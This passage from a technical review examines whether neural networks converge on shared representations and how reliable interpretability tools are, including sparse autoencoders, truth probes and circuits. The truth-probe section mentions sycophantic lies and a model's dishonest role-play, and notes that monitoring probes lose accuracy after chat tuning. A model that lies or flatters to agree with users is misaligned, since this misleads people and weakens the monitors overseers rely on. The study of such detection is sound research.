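where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the rescaled distances in the two networks and a smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at *τ* = 1, 0.39 at *τ* = 0.1 and almost nothing at *τ* = 0.01. At *τ* = 0.1, the average scores for neighbours and trees fell to 39% and 35% of their original values, and at 0.01 both fell below 6%. A stricter test always lowers the scores, so it matters more that their increase with model size also flattened. You and colleagues call the convergence of neighbours and trees "robust", but they mean that it remains after calibration. They measured no robustness to shift.

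### Why the tests disagree

Shi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to some tests being stricter than others. If two networks give the same distances between inputs, they also give the same order of distances and the same nearest neighbours for each input, but the reverse doesn't hold. In Huh and colleagues' idealised proof, the networks give the same distances, but the main experiments measured only shared neighbours.

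Shi and colleagues also question the two revisions. The shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so measuring tree overlap mostly repeats a comparison of nearest neighbours. The networks shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this overlap grows with model size.

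Their objection to the calibrated CKA result is that the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance score, which can rise faster with model size than the real score does. They measured the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, taking the best pair of layers each time:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
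| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so their correlations are weak evidence. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend had the same sign before and after calibration in all four families. They conclude that convergence in global similarity remains an open question.

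The evidence from neighbours also depends on how the activations are preprocessed. With the preprocessing that Huh and colleagues used, the BLOOMZ models became more similar to vision models as they grew, by both CKA and neighbour overlap. With a simpler way of rescaling the activations, both trends reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Because the trends depend on this choice, they are weak evidence about what larger models have in common.

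The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. As Shi and colleagues increased a set of images from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap of ten nearest neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. In a larger set the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the input, so the test becomes finer. Chance overlap also fell, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the models went from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. These changes offer another explanation for a similar fall in an earlier study, which took it as a sign that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues, like the others, didn't measure robustness.

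*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but argues that models alone are unlikely to explain it fully, because a representation also depends on the inputs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that alignment doesn't determine what a representation is about and may partly reflect spurious correlations. Even a perfect score on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between representations, wouldn't show that two networks have the same internal variables, because CKA ignores rotations.

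### Networks trained to resist harmful changes

Some researchers have tested whether robustness itself makes networks alike. An adversarial change is a small alteration to an image, often invisible to people, designed to make a network produce a wrong output. Adversarial training adds images altered this way to the training data. A network trained to withstand larger changes is more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

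In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (2022), Jones, Springer and colleagues reported that networks of different architectures become more similar as their robustness increases. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tested four architectures, each trained with two random seeds on the small images of CIFAR-10, and found that after adversarial training, even networks of different architectures largely ignored the same changes to an image.

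These results support the view that robust models find the same variables, because resisting more changes seems to leave fewer possible representations. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this idea with four similarity measures on three image datasets. On the full ImageNet dataset, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, only one measure showed a significant increase in similarity.

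They also compared predictions and found that more robust networks agreed less often about ordinary images. Less accurate networks can disagree more often, but the differences in accuracy were too small to make this much disagreement unavoidable. By three of the four measures, the networks' representations were more similar for the images on which they disagreed.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns the representation into an answer. When they replaced that layer in each network with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more often, although they lost some accuracy and robustness. So networks can have similar representations and still use them differently.

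In another experiment, Klabunde and colleagues tested which parts of an image the networks rely on. They altered a picture until one network represented it almost the same way as an unrelated target picture. The altered picture contained the features that this network used, such as a fish's fins, but could lack others that usually accompany them, such as a dark background. They then showed the altered picture to a second network. On all three datasets, the more robust the two networks were, the more similarly they represented it. This is the best evidence here that robustness leads networks to rely on the same features. However, the experiment tested only robustness to adversarial changes of limited size, which doesn't establish robustness to a new hospital or a different camera.

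### Retraining the same kind of network

Changing only the random seed tests more directly whether the training procedure determines a network's internal variables, because networks with different architectures or training data can differ for many reasons.

Klabunde and colleagues cite earlier evidence that separately trained networks sometimes arrive at the same internal variables and sometimes don't. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2024 that certain neurons recur in GPT-2 language models trained with different seeds. In 2023, two other groups, led by Zhong and by Chughtai, found that small networks can solve the same task with different algorithms. For example, one network could work out the time five hours after nine o'clock by adding the numbers and subtracting 12 from any total above 12, while another could turn an imaginary clock hand through five twelfths of a circle. Both would answer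 two o'clock, but only the first would have an internal variable equal to 14.

More recently, Shi and colleagues compared Pythia language models trained from different seeds. The overlap between the models' neighbours barely changed as the set of inputs grew and the comparison became finer. Each doubling of the set multiplied the overlap by about 0.99, compared with 0.86 for pairs of vision models and 0.67 for a vision model paired with a language model. This suggests that retrained copies share fine detail that models of different kinds don't, but the study included only four pairs of retrained models.

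They also trained many linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size met their criteria for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, nor did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. Adding a penalty on large weights made agreement reliable from 4,096 training examples up. Starting from small weights had the same effect, as did using the same weights to compress and reconstruct. More data alone did not produce agreement, because the error depends only on the function the network computes.

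The theory predicted the results for image classifiers less well. Shi and colleagues used 250,000 training images to compare the nine internal coordinates from which the last layer computes its answer. With a penalty on large weights, all 96 pairs of retrained networks agreed on both distances and neighbours. Without the penalty, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they wouldn't do so reliably. Ordinary training therefore made these networks more alike than the theory required. None of these experiments included a distribution shift.

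Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds treat seed-specific details as noise. This can hide real differences. They cite work in which networks close to acquiring an ability fell into groups that generalised differently and had different internal mechanisms. A test under distribution shift could reveal such differences, because the networks compute different functions.

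### Reading one network with several sparse autoencoders

Many claims about individual features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so researchers have also asked whether SAEs find the same features each time they are trained. Training a second SAE with a new seed leaves the language model unchanged, so any difference in the features comes from the SAE's training. Even if the features match, we still don't know whether a retrained language model would contain them.

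Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model, Llama 3 8B, and found that two that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026). Overlap was lower when the SAEs could use more features at once and higher after longer training.

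In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the activity of one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Two features counted as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the others), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

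The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them only slightly worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Automatic explanations of unstable features more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation, while those of stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings.

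As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activity in every SAE, even though their individual directions changed, so they aren't simply noise. Suppose three features point in perpendicular directions. A new feature that mixes them equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it matches none of them, but it lies within the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is the ambiguity of axes that the theorems describe, confined to part of the representation. SAEs trained on real activity may also be unstable for other reasons.

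As a control, sparse autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few of the resulting features were stable, but automatic explanations of them could score well. A high-scoring explanation is therefore poor evidence that a feature will reappear.

The share of features that are stable depends considerably on the SAE's design. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the fixed limit on active features with a penalty on activity, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, with about 62 active at a time. But this SAE explained 83% of the variation in the model's activity instead of 89%. Longer training also reduced instability at first, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

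Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs for each of three limits on the smallest Pythia model. They counted a feature as stable if it reappeared in both of the other SAEs:

| Features allowed at once | Stable features | Features active often enough to study |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 97.3% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21.4% |

The collapse at 256 is partly due to features that were hardly ever active, but only about 16% of the remaining features were stable. The figure for 64 isn't directly comparable with the 52% for GPT-2, because a test with two SAEs is easier to pass than one with 95. A feature with an 80% chance of reappearing in each new SAE would pass the two-SAE test 64% of the time, but would almost never reappear in 95% of a large set of SAEs.

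Lim and colleagues also found that they could predict from a single SAE which features would reappear. The best single predictor was crowding. Features were more likely to reappear if their directions were close to those of other features in the same SAE. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer many interchangeable directions. Mistaken matches between neighbouring features are unlikely to explain this result, because matched features were active on nearly the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation.

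All three of their SAEs saw the training data in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, reported much lower figures for the same layer of the same Pythia model. Fewer than 10% of the features in their ordinary SAEs had a match above 0.7, and fewer than 2% passed a stricter test that also compared how each SAE detects a feature. A penalty on large weights raised the stricter figure to about 35% of the features still in use, but when the SAE could use 40 features at once, the penalty also cut the number in use from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

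These studies tested whether SAEs find the same directions. They did not test whether a direction keeps its meaning when the text changes, and none measured the language model's robustness. Evidence about different language models is more limited. Lan and colleagues (2024), cited by Lim and colleagues, found that the overall arrangement of SAE features recurs across models, especially in their middle layers. Lim and colleagues' method for predicting stability worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as on the one they developed it for. The same clues therefore identify stable features in each model, but the features could differ between models.

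### A force law inferred from predictions

An observer can also infer a model's variables from its outputs, without choosing an instrument to read its internals. Vafa and colleagues did this for an orbit model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They compared the implied force law with Newton's but not with the laws implied by retrained copies, so we can't tell whether another training run would lead to the same wrong formula. Their evidence that the model predicts well was its accuracy on the orbital paths, which is weaker than robustness over a stated set of shifts.

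A model could predict planets' paths without a correct law of force. Suppose one planet circles a star every year at a distance of 1 unit, and another circles it every 8 years at a distance of 4 units. In a circular orbit, the acceleration towards the star is proportional to the distance divided by the square of the period. This gives 1 for the first planet and 4/64, or 1/16, for the second, as Newton's inverse-square law requires. But a model could follow each planet separately, working out its period from its earlier positions and continuing the circle, without relating the two accelerations.

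Such a model would even be robust to a change of star. Planets at the same distance move faster around a heavier star, but the model would infer the new periods from the planets' earlier positions. It would fail if a passing star changed the orbits, because the old periods would no longer predict where the planets go.

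## What robustness can and cannot support in claims about a model's insides

A network can pass tests under distribution shift without containing what researchers claim to have found inside it, just as a model can predict orbits without having learned a law of force. Researchers may still infer that a network represents a concept when a probe trained to read that concept from the network's activity works on new datasets. They also isolate circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce some behaviour, and take success on shifted data as a sign that they have found the mechanism. When a feature's effect survives changes to the input, they may conclude that the feature is meaningful.

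### Probes that work on new datasets

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activity inside the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a probe on each of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, events in fiction and ethical judgements. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and also worked well on the other four.

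This supports the conclusion that a linear formula can separate true from false statements of all five kinds using the network's activity. But the formula might rely on something that merely accompanies truth in all five sets. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out that truth in ordinary text correlates with style, topic and how often a claim appears.

Ying and colleagues asked the model to play a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true one counts as the lie. On this test, a probe that detected literal truth would score near 0, and one that detected whether a statement fits the user's expectations would score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, both on this test and on another in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user.

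Negation exposes a similar problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from a model's fourth layer onwards, but between the fourth and tenth layers they scored close to 0 on negated versions of the same facts. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A probe would behave this way in the earlier layers if it detected whether "Paris" and "France" are associated, because that predicts truth in "Paris is in France" and falsehood in "Paris is not in France".

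*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) responds to such failures by ranking transfer to new data above accuracy on familiar data. That is an improvement, but the result depends on which new data the researcher picks. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), truth probes for medical answers largely kept working when the linguistic register changed, but failed on negation and when moved from one set of exam questions to another.

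A probe's failure to transfer also doesn't prove that the model lacks a general truth direction. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it worked on all of them, so a widely valid direction existed and the narrower probes had missed it. They then tested whether the model uses such directions by adding them to its activity. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general direction slightly lowered its performance. The direction that worked on the most data therefore had the weakest evidence of a causal role. It might not count as a feature for truth under the stricter definition of Barez and colleagues, which requires causal influence.

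### Circuits that work on new prompts

GPT-2 small completes "When Anna and Ben went out, Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. They described its algorithm in three steps: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail. Adding "Anna was happy" in the middle makes both names appear twice, and one more sentence about Anna makes her name appear three times. The table gives the average lead of the correct name over the wrong one, in log-probability:

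| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Correct name appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Correct name appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit's performance barely drops under the shift, but it is now much better than that of the model the circuit is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the test. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the activity on every path outside it with an average value. Here, only Ben's second mention can still reach the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit always suppresses "Ben". In the full model, an important head divides its attention between the two repeated names.

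Searching for new circuits on the new prompts gave better evidence. The new circuits contained all the original heads, and their connections overlapped with the original ones by 92% and 85%. We can conclude that the same heads take part in both tasks, but not that they carry out the three-step algorithm.

Good average performance can also hide failures on familiar data. According to *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), this circuit's output can differ greatly from the full model's even on prompts from the original task, such as those with romantic contexts.

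A circuit may also work on varied data because it contains several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied addition and a task about which object is in which box. A score of 1 means a circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour, and 0 means it recovers none of it. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition, so the tasks seem to use different mechanisms. A circuit found from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits.

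The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, just one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did.

### Neurons whose effect survives rephrasing

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model to choose between two options for the capital of a country. For each of ten questions, he selected 12 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The pattern held when the questions were rephrased, and zeroing a group of neurons chosen on the original questions reduced the preference by 24% on ten new ones.

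These neurons look like a robust feature for knowledge of capitals by the usual standards, but the model's preference barely changed when Yavuz replaced their activity with its values from other capital questions. Their activity was nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a difference of only about 0.12 from its average on other questions. The answer depends on this constant signal much as a digital thermometer depends on its battery, which is needed for a reading in every room but whose voltage doesn't indicate the temperature.

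The constancy also explains the robustness, because a signal that doesn't depend on the question persists when the question changes. The experiment shows that the neurons affect the answer, but gives no evidence that they hold information about any particular capital.

### Whether interpretation requires stability

Žliobaitė concludes that robustness alone can't show that a feature matches a stable quantity. Her own experiment compared only outputs, but the evidence above from probes, circuits and neurons supports her conclusion. She also makes the stronger claim that measurement stability is a "diagnostic precondition for interpretability", comparable to identifiability in causal inference. If she is right, explanations produced after training are meaningful only to the extent that the underlying measurement is stable.

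An explanation can be true of one model without holding for retrained copies. If covering the surgical ink in a photograph changes a skin-lesion classifier's diagnosis, this classifier relies on ink, even if a retrained copy would not. A hospital can use that explanation to correct or withdraw the model, just as it can trust a single model's readings after checking them against a reference. Differences between retrained copies can also be worth explaining, which requires true statements about each copy.

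Claims about a type of model need more evidence than claims about a single model. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test for whether two models solve a task in the same way, without having to describe that way. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, and check whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is near 0 if the model's own variants are always closer, and near 1 if they have no tendency to be closer.

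On the task with the two names, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. An explanation of how GPT-2 solves this task would therefore probably be wrong for Pythia. But the families differ in more than their seeds, so these scores don't show how much retraining with a different seed would change the mechanism.

A probe that people reuse after further training also needs a new check, so a company that monitors its model with one would have to validate it again after each update. In Llama 70B, probes for ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic lies before the developers turned the model into a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. Ying and colleagues trained new probes for each version, so refitting didn't prevent the drop.

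Žliobaitė's requirement is therefore right for claims about types of model and for readings that must still hold after retraining. A related requirement applies even to a single model that never changes, because its explanation can depend on the analyst's choices. The explanation can vary with the seed of a sparse autoencoder, and circuit discovery involves many other sources of variation.

### Many explanations of one network

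Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on XOR, the rule by which two switches control a staircase light. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to examine every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each allowed about 536 consistent ways to interpret its units as logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also searched the network for two candidate algorithms. They found both, in 159 places altogether, and both passed every intervention test perfectly.

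As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs, a common way to make models more robust, reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

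Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so these numbers may not carry over. In a somewhat larger network that classified handwritten zeros and ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several incompatible explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but a researcher who reports which gate the network computes first has to rule out the alternatives. Stricter criteria that also account for the parts a circuit leaves out might eliminate some of these alternatives.

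In language models, an unstable explanation may reflect too little data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 connections means about 72 in common. With paraphrased prompts it was 0.80, so a circuit can be fairly robust to rewording and still depend heavily on the sample. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but caution that a unique circuit may exist even when the results are unstable.

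Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's settings by varying seven choices, such as how to switch off a component and how to score the result. Each option came from published software. There were 15,840 combinations for GPT-2 small on the task with the two names, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

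Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it came from a few components in late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and reduced the statement to early, middle or late layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. This is a fairer measure of how much analysts would disagree about where the mechanism is. Among random circuits of the same sizes, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the discovered circuits contain some information, but less than a confident report would suggest. The circuits also tended to succeed on different prompts, overlapping hardly more than chance,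 which counts against their being interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism. The study covers one model and one task.

The size of the parts that an analyst examines matters as well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. They asked how much of the circuit for each individual example recurs in at least half of the examples. They also compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits:

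| Parts of the network | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples, but mostly because they contained parts needed for every task, like the constant neurons in Yavuz's experiment. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but varied greatly between examples. The discovery method also had a large effect. For large components, circuits found by two methods for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than circuits found by one method for different tasks (0.56).

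Yavuz's second experiment shows how non-uniqueness affects a simple claim about neurons. He asked three small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the Lion King's main character (Scar). When he copied in the activity of 12 neurons from the easier question of who the main character is, the models often switched their answer to "Simba". This kind of switch occurred in 28 of 32 cases, and never when he used random neurons instead.

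Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were usually enough to reverse the model's preference. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data. These 12 neurons can therefore change the answer, but usually not all of them are necessary.

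### Guarantees for circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy. They delete a random part of the example set, search for a circuit in what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if the search includes it almost every time. A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that a component they keep would still qualify after a limited number of changes to the examples. The permitted number is

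*r* = ln(1.5 − *τ*)/ln *p*, rounded down,

where *p* is the probability of deleting each example and *τ* is the share of searches that must include the component. In their main experiments with images, *p* was 0.6 and *τ* was 0.95, which gives 1.17. The guarantee therefore covers one added, removed or replaced example. Deleting 90% of the examples would raise the limit to five, but each search would have only a tenth of the data to work with.

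The procedure seems to remove some shortcuts. For the class "digital watch", the neurons it discarded responded mostly to things that accompany watches, such as hands and wrists. The certified circuits also did better on shifted images, reaching 94% accuracy on a collection of difficult photographs, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model.

The last figure is a reason for caution, because a circuit that recognises 94% of the pictures can't be a faithful account of a model that recognises 7% of them. The test also uses only pictures of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. High accuracy under shift may therefore mean that pruning has biased the network towards one answer.

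Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour. The guarantee covers changes in the examples, but not retraining the model or choosing another discovery method.

### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept from this model under stated shifts | Accuracy on data from each of those shifts |
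| The probe reads the concept itself | Data in which the concept separates from whatever usually accompanies it, such as negated statements |
| The model uses the feature | Interventions that insert values from other inputs as well as zeros, with random units for comparison |
| These units are necessary | A search for other units that produce the same effect |
| This circuit is how the model does the task | Agreement with the full model on individual inputs, comparison with other tasks' circuits, and repeated searches with new samples and other reasonable settings |
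| Models of this type work this way | The same analysis on several separately trained models |
| A reading keeps its meaning after retraining | Comparison of old and new readings of the same inputs in every relevant context |

Only the last two claims require more than one trained model. For the last, a researcher can divide the variation in the readings into parts. Suppose a hospital trains several copies of a model, fits a probe for disease severity in each, and applies all the probes to the same patients. Write the reading of patient *i* by model *j* as

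*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is how far the patient's typical reading lies from it, and *b*ⱼ is the model's constant offset. The remainder, *c*ᵢⱼ, is large when a model reads a particular patient unusually high or low. If these three parts are independent, with variances of 64, 1 and 4, the share of the variation due to differences between patients is

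64/(64 + 1 + 4) = 64/69 ≈ 0.93.

The hospital can estimate the variances with a standard two-way analysis of variance. With 10 models and 200 patients, the expected mean squares are 4 + 10 × 64 = 644 for patients, 4 + 200 × 1 = 204 for models, and 4 for the remainder. Subtracting 4 from the first two and dividing by 10 and 200, respectively, gives variances of 64 for patients and 1 for models.

Even with a share as high as 0.93, two models' readings of the same patient typically differ by √(2 × (1 + 4)), or about 3.2 points. Correcting each model's offset would reduce this only to 2.8, because most of the disagreement depends on the patient.

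The number also doesn't show whether all the models share a mistake. If 16 of the 64 units of variance between patients came from the type of scanner, severity would account for only 48/69, or 0.70, of the variation, but the calculation would still give 0.93. The number depends on the patients as well as the models. If the patients had similar severities, the variance between them might be 4 instead of 64, and the number would fall to 4/9, or 0.44, with the same models.

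Like an average error, the number can also hide rare cases. The whole remainder could come from 1% of patients for whom its variance is 400, and two models would typically differ by about 28 points on those patients. The calculation also covers only the copies and the setting the hospital included. Comparing ten random seeds at one hospital doesn't show how new training data would affect the readings, or whether a reading of 50 means the same severity at another hospital.
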